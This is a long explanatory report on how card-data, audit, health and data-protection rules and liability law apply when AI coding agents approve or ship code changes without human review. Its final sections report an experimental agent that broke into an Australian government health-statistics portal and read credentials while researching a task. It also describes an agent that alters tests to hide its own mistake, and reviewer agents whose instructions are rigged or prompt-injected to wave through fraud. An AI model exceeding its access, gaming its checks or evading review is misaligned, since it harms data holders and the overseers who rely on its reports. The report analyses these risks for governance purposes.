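Unlike aviation standards, which specify how much evidence each piece of software needs, finance and data rules mostly state what a firm must protect and let it decide how to check its code. Two of the most common are the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) and SOC 2, neither of which is a law. Firms that handle card data must follow PCI DSS under their contracts with banks and card networks, and SOC 2 is a kind of audit report that business customers often demand from suppliers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers the financial reports of companies listed in the United States, and HIPAA is the American law on health records.

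| Rule | Operative words | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 6.2.3 | "reviewed prior to being released" | A controlled process | Whether a person or a program does the review |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 | "reviewed and approved by management" | A person's approval, if the firm reviews code manually | How closely the manager must look |
| PCI DSS 6.5.1 | "documented change approval by authorized parties" | A recorded approval | Whether an agent can be an authorised party |
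| PCI DSS 6.5.4 | "roles and functions are separated" | Separate roles | Whether agents can fill them |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404 | "adequate internal control structure" | A controlled process, usually with separate roles | How the company controls its code |
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | "tests, approves, and implements changes" | A controlled and recorded process | Who approves |
| HIPAA Security Rule | "a reasonable and appropriate level" of risk | A controlled process | Nearly everything about code |
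| GDPR, Article 32 | "a level of security appropriate to the risk" | A controlled process | Nearly everything about code |

Only one of these rules plainly requires a person to approve a code change, and it applies only if the firm chooses manual review. The drug manufacturing rules are much stricter and require two signatures on every master production record.

### Card data

PCI DSS requires a firm to review its own software for vulnerabilities before release and to correct what it finds. The review may be manual, automated or both, according to the requirement's text in WithPCI's *6.2.3 Bespoke and custom software is reviewed prior to being released*, part of an unofficial guide to the standard. WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* gives the extra conditions for manual review: someone other than the author, with knowledge of secure coding,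 must review the change, and management must approve it before release. "Management" here means an individual who is formally accountable for releases and is neither the author nor the reviewer.

Suppose an agent changes an online shop's checkout page and a developer reads and merges the change alone, as was usual in the GitHub sample described earlier. The shop has failed the requirement, because the developer can't be both reviewer and manager. Oddly, the conditions for manual review would not have applied if the shop had used only a program to review the change. An assessor might still object, since the explanatory note to 6.2.3 refers to sign-off by management.

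The automated review must also compare the code with secure coding guidelines and look for both known and emerging vulnerabilities. Vercel's classifier would not be enough by itself, because it rates how risky a change is and doesn't search for flaws. A strong reviewing agent comes closer to meeting this requirement, particularly if the team also runs a conventional security scanner.

Firms can also meet PCI DSS by showing that they achieve a requirement's stated objective another way. For manual review, the objective is a process that nobody can bypass and that "is effective at discovering security vulnerabilities". Approving code without examining it would not meet that objective, even if the record named two people. WithPCI also reproduces the standard's guidance that review is tiring and best done in small amounts, and that firms should monitor reviewers' workload.

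Requirement 6.5.1 applies to every change to the firm's live systems, however the firm reviews its code. For each change, the firm must record the reason and the effect on security, test the change, plan for failure and get approval from an authorised party. The requirement doesn't explicitly require this party to be human.

The PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, has since published *AI Principles*, though only as guidance. The Council argues that an AI system can't accept responsibility and so should not give management-level approvals. Agents may write, test and deploy software, but a human should always be involved in the whole process and responsible for overseeing it.

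In an example about installing patches, the council accepts that a responsible person might approve each system separately or, after a risk analysis, give blanket approval. Under blanket approval, each patch would ship unattended, because nobody would have decided on that particular one. The council doesn't extend the example to code that a firm's own agents write. A payment firm would take a risk by relying on the comparison, because a vendor has usually tested a patch before offering it, whereas an agent's edit to the checkout page is new.

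The PCI Security Standards Council also wants one individual to be responsible for an agent's actions, and it wants logs that, where possible, let an auditor follow the agent's prompts and reasoning. It accepts action without prior approval in one situation, when an agent isolates or slows part of a network during an attack. Even then, it warns that attackers might provoke the agent into shutting down a service.

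### Software behind the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 makes a listed company's management responsible for its controls over financial reporting and requires management to assess each year whether they work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also report on them. The section covers software because software produces many of the figures, though it doesn't mention code review.

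Suppose a manufacturer's accounting system records revenue only when goods have shipped `and` the customer has accepted them. If an agent changes the `and` to `or`, the system records revenue for every order that has shipped. If $40 million of shipped goods were still awaiting acceptance at the end of a quarter, reported revenue would be $40 million too high. Investors might buy shares based on that figure before anyone corrected it.

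Auditors therefore examine how a company controls changes to such programs. Under AS 2201, the American standard for these audits, an auditor may rely on an earlier test of an automated calculation if the calculation hasn't changed since that test and the controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective. If an agent edits the revenue calculation every few weeks, the auditor can't rely on earlier tests, so the company saves engineers' time but pays for more of the auditor's. This may be one reason Meta keeps code covered by the Act out of RADAR, its system for merging low-risk changes.

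Separation of duties comes mainly from a framework published by COSO, a group of accounting associations. Most listed companies use it to assess their controls. Under the framework, management should separate incompatible duties but can use alternative controls where separation isn't practical.

American securities law also allows approval by category. Since 1977 it has required companies to carry out transactions under management's "general or specific authorization", so a manager can approve a class of payments in advance. The provision covers transactions, not code changes, so a company could cite it only by analogy for letting agents merge a defined class of changes. The analogy is weak where an agent decides which changes belong to the class.

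### Health records and personal data

The HIPAA Security Rule binds hospitals and the suppliers that handle electronic health records for them. They must carry out an "accurate and thorough" assessment of the risks to those records, reduce the risks to a reasonable and appropriate level, and re-evaluate their safeguards when their operations change. The rule doesn't require a person to approve code changes, so a supplier could argue that its agents' checks are good enough, but its risk assessment would have to cover those checks. To be thorough, the assessment would need to include prompt injection and faults that don't appear in the diff.

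The rule is more definite about the software, which must allow access only to "those persons or software programs that have been granted access rights". The hospital's altered access check would violate this requirement as soon as it went live, whether a person, an agent or nobody had approved it. The coding agent is also a software program, so it may not read live patient records unless somebody has granted it access. Another provision requires a way to record and examine activity in systems that hold health records, so leaving out the access log would also be a violation.

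The GDPR similarly requires security that suits the risk, taking account of cost and "the state of the art". Firms must also regularly test whether their measures work. The reference to the state of the art could eventually count against firms that use only human reviewers. If agents find most serious bugs for $3 a review, a hospital supplier that relied on one human reviewer might have to explain why it didn't also use agents.

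Article 22 of the GDPR limits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It would generally cover software that refuses somebody a loan. An agent that merges a pull request is deciding about code, so the article doesn't require a human reviewer for the merge, even if the code later affects thousands of patients.

### SOC 2 and the companies' claims

Vercel argues that compliance frameworks require "a well-defined change management program, not specifically manual peer review". This largely matches the text of the rules in the table, but the drug rules show that it isn't true of every regulated industry. Vercel's own list of what matters also includes approval, and the harder question is who can give it, because the frameworks differ.

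SOC 2, the only framework that Vercel names, is among the most flexible. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes its criteria. The change management criterion, CC8.1, calls for a company to authorise, document, test and approve changes, but doesn't specify who must approve them. Supplementary notes suggest, but do not require, preventing any one user from both developing and releasing code.

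Each company writes its own controls to meet the criteria, and the auditor tests those controls. If a supplier's control reads "a second engineer approves every change", a change that only an agent approved would count as an exception, however good the code. If the control reads "software rates every change and an engineer approves those rated HIGH", the same change could pass, as long as it was rated below HIGH and the auditor accepts the control as suitable. A firm that wants to ship unattended must therefore rewrite its controls first, as BNY is doing with its review policies.

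Some practitioners are unsure how auditors will respond to AI-only code reviews. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, RK asked other users of the compliance software Vanta whether anyone had passed an audit without human approvers, and how to stop Vanta's automated tests from marking agent-approved merges as failures.

Vercel involved its head of governance, risk and compliance from the start and believes its records have improved. Every change now comes with a written risk assessment, which gives an auditor more to examine than a click alone. But a model can write a persuasive explanation for a wrong label, so the assessment is better evidence that the process ran than that the change was safe.

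Intercom goes further, saying it worked with its auditor, Schellman, to confirm that its automated reviews and the evidence they produce meet the requirements of SOC 2, HIPAA and several other frameworks. Doing this before expanding the system was sensible, but this is Intercom's account of its auditor's view. It doesn't quote Schellman or identify a report, the period covered or the controls tested. An auditor can find a planned process acceptable without having tested whether it works.

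A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a company's controls. The opinion provides reasonable assurance, not a guarantee. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months.

Auditors usually test a sample of changes. At the rate Vercel reports, its agent approves about 12,000 changes a year. If 1% of them lacked the required risk assessment and an auditor checked 25 at random, the auditor would have a 78% chance of missing them all. Even checking every change would show only that each had an assessment, because the auditor doesn't read the code for faults such as an `or` that should be an `and`. A customer can reasonably take a clean report as evidence that the supplier follows its own procedures, but needs other evidence that those procedures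 catch faults.

HIPAA has no official certification. The US Department of Health and Human Services doesn't endorse private certificates, and holding one doesn't relieve a firm of its legal duties. Schellman can compare Intercom's safeguards with HIPAA's requirements, but the department could still find a violation after a breach. The GDPR provides for approved certification schemes, but a certificate doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility under that law either.

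### Whether two agents can separate duties

Intercom argues that an auditor expects the same evidence no matter who approved a change. This is reasonable for test results and logs, but not for separation of duties, which is a rule about who does what.

The rule guards against fraud as well as mistakes. Suppose a bank's engineer wants to divert a fraction of a cent from each interest payment to her own account. If a colleague must approve her change, she has to deceive him or persuade him to join in. If one agent writes the code, another approves it, and she can edit both agents' instructions, she can tell the first to add the transfer and the second to ignore it. The record would show separate user accounts for the author and the reviewer even though she made both decisions.

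Writing and reviewing code are truly separate duties if the bank's security team controls the reviewing agent's instructions, risk threshold and credentials. To get around the review, the engineer would then have to deceive the agent, for example through prompt injection, or recruit somebody on that team.

A bank needs to separate control of its agents and also reduce the errors they share. An engineer who controls two models from different companies gets a partly independent check on her mistakes, but the bank gets no protection against fraud by her. The bank is better protected against fraud if two teams each control a copy of the same model, but both copies may miss the same fault.

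A payment firm that tries to meet PCI DSS requirement 6.5.4 by giving two agents different accounts would probably also need a different accountable person behind each agent. The requirement refers to separate "roles and functions", not separate people, but its purpose is accountability, and the PCI Security Standards Council's position is that an AI system can't be held responsible. The standard allows small teams to use other procedures that achieve the same accountability.

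Two agents run by one team therefore satisfy the principle only if different people control them and neither person can release a change alone. Many arrangements would fail that test. Intercom's engineers, for example, write and refine the guidance that its reviewing agent follows. That probably makes the agent better at reviewing, but it also lets the engineers influence how their own code is reviewed. An auditor should ask who approves changes to that guidance and whether any administrator can switch off the approval rule.

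### The gap in US bank supervision

Regulators also examine banks, and their guidance on AI changed twice in 2026. Since 2011, American regulators had expected banks to follow detailed guidance on model risk, which is the risk of losses from a faulty or misused model. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that guidance with new guidance known as SR 26-2, introduced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

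The guidance divides a bank's software slightly awkwardly. It covers a statistical model that scores loan applicants, but not an agent that edits the model's code or one that approves the edit. It also excludes software that merely follows set rules, such as a program that calculates a fixed fee.

Banks are still expected to control their use of agents despite the exclusion. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article, quotes a footnote stating that a bank's existing "risk management and governance practices should guide" its controls over tools the guidance doesn't cover. A bank that let an agent merge changes to its payment system would still have to follow its own change-control policy. The guidance itself isn't enforceable, but according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, regulators may still act if poor model risk management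 leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

The article also argues that banks can hardly validate AI tools before use when vendors keep updating them. As with draft Annex 22, this difficulty matters more for an agent that approves changes than for one that only writes them.

In April the agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The request was still only planned in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The agencies don't appear to have published it since. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes what seems to be a separate request, in which the FDIC asks how its technology examinations can distinguish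 unsafe adoption from controlled experiments. In September, Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies' exclusion.

On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*, which covers generative and agentic systems. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), no other federal bank regulator had released an AI-specific framework.

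The OCC's supervisory framework ties controls to the harm a system could do, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers. An agent that drafts internal documents under human control, with no access to customer or financial data, would be in Tier 4, the least risky. An agent that merges changes to a payment system would probably be in Tier 1, because it has considerable autonomy and its mistakes could affect customers.

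The OCC distinguishes between a person who approves each action beforehand and one who watches a system act independently and can intervene. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that the choice between them should depend on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy and whether its actions can be reversed. The person also needs enough expertise, information, authority and time to stop the system, and merely clicking a button may not count as human oversight.

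In October, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the three agencies were already asking banks how they approve and audit agents' actions, whether humans remain involved in key decisions, and how a bank can shut an agent down (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

The OCC's framework also suggests that banks define in writing, and in testable terms, what each agent may do. If a bank asks an agent to correct a fee calculation and the agent also rewrites part of the login code, Mayer Brown's summary indicates that an examiner could treat this as a control failure, even if the new login code works.

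## Who answers when an unattended change does harm

Supervisors such as the OCC can object to a bank's controls before anything goes wrong. After a change harms someone, the public usually wants an explanation and the injured person wants compensation. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for an outcome, and liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished for it. They can fall on different people. A company can settle a claim without anyone explaining the fault, or an executive can apologise to a parliament without the company paying anything.

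Suppose an agent at a hospital's software supplier changes `and` to `or` in the access check, and a doctor reads her neighbour's psychiatric notes. The neighbour might hold any of six parties responsible.

| Party | Duty | What someone must prove | What limits the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who set the task | Reasonable care at work | A careless instruction that caused the harm | The employer usually pays |
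| Approver, if there was one | Reasonable care in examining the change | A competent reviewer would have refused it | Careful reviewers also miss such faults |
| Senior manager | In British banking, reasonable steps to prevent breaches | A breach in the manager's area and a missing step | Only regulators can enforce this duty |
| Deploying firm, here the hospital | Protecting its patients and their data | Varies; under the GDPR the firm must show its security was adequate | The firm can't transfer its legal duty to a supplier |
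| Software supplier | Keeping its contract and selling safe products | A broken promise, carelessness or, in the EU, a defect | Contracts cap what business customers recover |
| Model developer | Reasonable care, and perhaps product safety | A fault in the agent that led to the harm | "As is" terms and low caps |

If the change shipped unattended, nobody approved it, and the obvious person to question is whoever decided that nobody needed to.

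### Proving that somebody was careless

Outside the special rules for products and personal data, an injured person usually has to prove negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, didn't take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence at work, so the injured person would normally sue the firm, not the engineer. *When Machines Malpractice* (Usback, 2025) applies this to Australian hospitals, which remain liable for negligent staff even when AI influenced the decision. Usback thinks courts are unlikely to accept sole reliance on an AI's recommendation as a defence.

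Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. If the patient's only complaint is that no person read the change, she has to show that a reader would more likely than not have caught the fault. In Yang and colleagues' sample of bugs, human reviewers caught only 36% of those the best agent missed. A court that took this figure at face value would reject her claim, because 36% is below one half. Her lawyer would do better to argue that the supplier should have tested whether a doctor from another ward could open the record, since that test would have exposed the fault every time. Skipping an agent's review might also be riskier in court than skipping a person's, because the best agent found 71.9% of all the bugs.

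*California AB 316* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. Purolea's owner offered the FDA a similar excuse when she said her agent hadn't told her about a legal requirement. The law firm Baker Botts says the California law took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

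It is narrow because the patient must still prove the rest of her case. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) leaves in place the state's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. The supplier could still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the fault, that something else caused the harm, or that the hospital was partly to blame. The law covers both developers and users, but it gives courts no formula for dividing the damages among the hospital, the supplier and the company that built the model.

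AB 316's definition of AI seems wide enough to include a coding agent, because it covers systems whose outputs can influence "virtual environments". There is still some doubt about whether the law covers an agent's code, because the patient was harmed by an ordinary program that an AI had edited, perhaps months earlier. A supplier would gain little by arguing that it doesn't, because the supplier still chose to release the agent's work.

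### Senior managers and boards

Executives who decide how much checking a firm does are seldom held liable under negligence law. Britain created a separate duty for bank executives after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to hold individual bankers responsible. The Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016 and requires each bank to state in writing which executive is responsible for which part of its business. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the responsible manager, but they must prove that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

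TSB's failed migration shows how this works for software. In April 2018 the British bank moved its customers' data to a new platform built and run by Sabis, a company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, Banco Sabadell. The data arrived intact, but the platform failed immediately, affecting all of TSB's branches and a large share of its 5.2 million customers. The bank didn't return to normal until December. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, and regulators fined it £48.65 million in December 2022.

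In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer at the time of the migration. He paid £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA fined him for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised Sabis properly, not for missing a fault in the code. Before the launch, Sabis gave TSB a letter about the readiness of the many other suppliers it depended on. Parts of the letter described what those suppliers expected to do, not what they had finished, and Abarca did not make sure that TSB investigated further.

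A bank that lets agents merge changes to its payment system could make the same mistake by relying on the model developer's benchmark score, which measures how the model did on other people's code. If the payment system then failed, the PRA would probably ask the responsible executive what he knew about the agent's errors on the bank's own code, whether anyone had checked a sample of the changes it approved, and who could alter its instructions. Good answers could protect him even if the agent had let a serious fault through, because his duty is to take reasonable steps.

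The European Union gives a similar duty to the whole board. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 5, the management body is ultimately responsible for the firm's technology risk, and its members must keep their knowledge up to date so that they understand that risk. Article 9 requires firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify every change to their systems in a controlled way, and requires management to approve the process. More detailed rules under DORA also call for the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and carry them out.

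None of this clearly requires a person to approve each change. A board could approve a process in which agents release low-risk changes, but its members would need to understand it well enough to defend it. National authorities can penalise individual board members where national law makes them responsible. Using an outside supplier doesn't help them, because DORA leaves a financial firm fully responsible for the technology services it buys.

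Hospitals and pump makers have no equivalent of the British regime. European device makers must employ a qualified person, but that person may have had no say in whether agents approve code.

### Strict liability in the European Union

From December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives a European patient hurt by a faulty pump a simpler claim. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products whether or not anyone was careless, and it defines software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. It makes no difference whether a person read the code, so a pump maker can't defend itself by showing that three engineers approved the change.

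The patient still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive helps with each. If she makes a plausible case, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form she can understand. For an agent's change, that might include the task description, the test results and the reviewing agent's comments. Judges must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the required evidence, if the product doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect was likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

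The manufacturer has few defences. It can normally escape liability by proving that the defect arose after it sold the product, but not if the defect came from an update under its control. It would therefore be liable for a dosing fault that an agent introduced into a three-year-old pump. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the firm itself knew. If a $3 review by an agent would have found the fault, this defence should fail. Countries may remove it for particular types of product.

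The directive is much less useful to the patient whose records leaked, because it covers only certain kinds of damage.

| Harm from a faulty change | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A pump gives a patient ten times the intended dose | Yes, including medical costs and lost income |
| An update erases the health diary on a person's phone | Yes, unless she can restore it at no cost |
| A doctor reads a neighbour's diagnosis without cause | Not by itself |
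| A hospital loses its own records | No, because it uses them professionally |
| A shop loses a day's sales | No |

A leak that caused a medically recognised psychological illness might count as personal injury. Otherwise the patient has to rely on data-protection law. The GDPR lets people claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that the organisation holding the data must prove that its security was appropriate. The amounts can be small. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for a person whose Facebook data had been scraped. Compensation for leaked psychiatric notes would presumably be higher. HIPAA gives American patients no right to sue, so they have to use state law.

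#### Old pumps, new updates and coding agents

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, though one of its recitals implies that it also covers products placed on the market that day. Older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985. A manufacturer can bring an old pump under the new rules by modifying it substantially, for example with an update that gives it a new purpose and creates a new hazard. A small repair to an alarm wouldn't bring the pump under the new rules, however badly the repair went wrong.

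Member states must also turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). A patient in a country that misses the deadline generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, because directives bind governments. Her country's courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The new rules are hard to apply to coding agents. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, and the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A model running inside the pump would be a component. But an agent that wrote the pump's firmware stays on its developer's servers, and the directive doesn't count mere source code as a product. The patient could argue that the agent is a defective product, but she would have to show that it was less safe than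 the public is entitled to expect. That could be difficult, because most buyers know that agents make mistakes. For now, a pump maker should assume that it will face the claim alone and have to recover what it can from the developer under their contract.

### What contracts disclaim

The customer probably won't recover much under that contract. Sellers of business software and AI services commonly provide the product "as is" and cap their liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. If a hospital supplier spends $300,000 a year on a model and a leak costs it $20 million, such a cap would leave it with at least 98.5% of the loss. The hospital supplier will usually have a similar cap in its own contract with the hospital.

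These clauses divide the loss between businesses, but they don't bind a patient who never signed them. The European Union's directive also bars contracts and national laws from limiting what a manufacturer owes an injured person. It does let a small software firm agree with a manufacturer that the manufacturer won't recover its losses from the firm, but the patient can still claim in full.

The sharpest criticism of current contract terms comes from the Stanford Law School essay on StrongDM, a security company whose team shipped code that no human had written or reviewed. The essay identifies three gaps. Nobody knows whether the engineers, the model's developer or the seller would be liable for an error that no person had seen. Nobody knows what to disclose, because a customer told that the software passed a satisfaction threshold has no standard for judging that threshold. And contracts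 now excuse the absence of any review with the same wording that once excused mistakes in code engineers had reviewed.

The liability gap the essay describes looks smaller in Europe, where the new directive makes the manufacturer of an unsafe product liable however it wrote the code. But StrongDM sold access management to other businesses. If its software had let an intruder into a customer's database, the loss would mostly have been commercial. The directive doesn't cover commercial losses, so who paid would have depended on the contract. The essay is most persuasive about this kind of software.

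As a remedy, the essay suggests that a seller confident enough to drop human review could offer a warranty based on the checks it uses instead, such as its satisfaction score, the range of its scenarios and how closely its replicas match the real services. The essay says nobody has offered such terms, because investors would see them as extra liability and insurers have no category for software produced this way.

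### Whether insurers exclude AI

Insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate category of risk, mainly to exclude it from cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many American insurers, published optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, for use from January 2026. One of them removes cover for bodily injury and property damage as well as harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professional firms. Other insurers sell cover for AI risks. Since 2018, for example, Munich Re has insured AI systems against performing worse than promised.

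Exclusions are optional, so only some firms' policies will have one. Where there is one, whether it applies to agent-written code will depend largely on its wording. Verisk's excludes injury "arising out of" generative AI. Suppose a drug pump running agent-written code overdoses a patient. The pump runs fixed code and contains no model. The insurer would argue that the injury arose out of the agent that wrote the code, while the pump maker would blame its own testing. A pump maker should settle this with its insurer in writing before it lets agents ship anything, or it may find out in court that it isn't covered.

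### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

The clearest recent example of a company answering for an agent involves regulated data only indirectly and does not involve a software release. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the answer, and on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

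According to OpenAI's later email to the agency, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, without a password. It then read parts of the program's files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

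Nobody noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, but waited another 29 days to report it. It then emailed an address meant for public tip-offs, and the agency didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but according to Anews, the company acknowledged in its public apology at the end of September that the model had done so.

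The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach on 24 September. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and presented its work with the government as a way to "take accountability". On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, travelled to Sydney to answer questions from a parliamentary committee. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he admitted the response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted more facts before telling anyone, and now thinks it is better to report with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

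So the company answered publicly for its agent and didn't blame the model or an individual engineer. The government had to answer too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why government systems hadn't detected the intrusion.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted Australia to prosecute OpenAI and hold its officers accountable. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie says that would be difficult. Unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence, but an agent has no legal personality and can't hold an intention, so a prosecutor would have to prove that a person or the company had the necessary intention or knowledge, even though nobody had told the agent to break in. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And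 The Looming Problem Of Criminal Scienter* describes the same problem in American law and says prosecutors may turn to civil statutes, which often don't require a guilty mind.

By November the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI was not expected to face any penalty. These details need some caution because they come from HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article compiled partly by AI from other news reports. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* is a firmer source on the government's plans for compulsory reporting by AI companies and a regulator able to impose significant penalties, in legislation due in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell the victims.

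HeadTopics also reports that officials are considering an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI. Britain already uses this approach for bribery. A company is guilty if someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe, unless the company can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Such an offence for AI would avoid Hattie's problem, because the prosecutor could point to missing safeguards and wouldn't have to prove intent.

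Responsibility was easier to assign in the portal case than in most, because OpenAI had built the model, set the task and run the agent. If a hospital supplier had run the same model under contract, the two companies could have blamed each other.

### Whether paying for the harm is enough

One economic argument for letting firms decide depends on their paying for all the harm their software does. A firm in that position will review changes whenever the review is worth its cost, so regulators don't need to specify who reviews which changes. The firm can also choose a better check than human review if one exists.

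Liability often won't persuade a supplier to review changes, because the supplier can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose one change in 100,000 contains a serious missed fault, a reviewer would catch 36% of these faults, and each would cause $100 million in harm. A review then prevents an average of $360 in harm and costs $50. But if the supplier is worth only $5 million, the review saves its owners an average of just $18, so they would rationally skip it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Even a large firm can lose the money it would need to pay for the harm, as Knight Capital nearly did in 45 minutes.

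Faults that nobody traces have the same effect. If only one breach in ten led to a successful claim, a supplier able to pay the full $100 million would still expect to save just $36 per change by reviewing it. Patients may never learn that a neighbour opened their records, and a patient who would receive €100 may not bother to sue.

Compulsory insurance could solve part of this. An insurer that covered the whole $100 million would charge for the risk, and might offer a lower premium to a supplier with better checks. But insurers would have to be willing to sell such cover, and some are excluding AI from their policies. The EU's directive lets countries compensate victims when the liable firm is insolvent, but doesn't require it.

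A different objection to relying on liability is that some harm is irreversible. Money can pay for a patient's treatment after an overdose, but it can't make a disclosed diagnosis secret again or bring back someone who has died. Courts do award money for deaths, and society still allows driving, but drivers need a licence and working brakes as well as insurance. Where mistakes can kill, the law seldom accepts a promise to pay as a substitute for precautions. Liability makes a pump maker more careful, and it is a good reason to let a shop release its own website unattended, but patients still have a reasonable claim to some assurance that a pump is safe before it reaches them.

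### Whether a signature secures accountability

The opposite argument is that a person should sign each change because someone must be answerable. With a signature, investigators know whom to ask, and an engineer who expects to explain a change may review it more carefully. If she can refuse it, the patient also gets a decision from somebody who didn't write the code.

But a signature can put the blame on a person who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

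One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control panel light showed that the system had ordered the valve to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They then reduced the emergency cooling. Early accounts blamed them, although the designers had chosen what the light would show. An engineer who approves an agent's change because the tests passed can be similarly misled. If the agent altered the test to match its mistake, a pass shows only that the code and the test agree.

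Responsibility also depends on workload. Suppose a firm gives its reviewers about 12 minutes for each change and knows that they miss eight in ten planted faults. If a real fault gets through, the reviewer on duty did about as well as any colleague would have. Disciplining her would give the firm someone to blame but wouldn't make the next fault less likely to ship. The manager who accepted that workload and miss rate had far more control over the outcome.

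TSB's case is a better model because the PRA fined an executive for something within his power. Abarca could have insisted on firmer evidence from Sabis. The model is imperfect because TSB's whole board had approved the migration, and his £81,620 fine was less than 0.2% of what the bank paid. But the PRA held him personally responsible for the decision about how much checking was enough, and someone makes that decision whether or not anyone reads each change.

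A hospital supplier could apply the same principle without waiting for a law. An executive could sign the rules on which changes agents may release, and the latest figures on how many faults those rules let through. Engineers who approve individual changes would answer for carelessness, but only if they had the time and information to review each change and the authority to refuse it. If an engineer kept refusing changes because she couldn't examine them properly, the executive would have to slow the releases or explain in writing why he hadn't.
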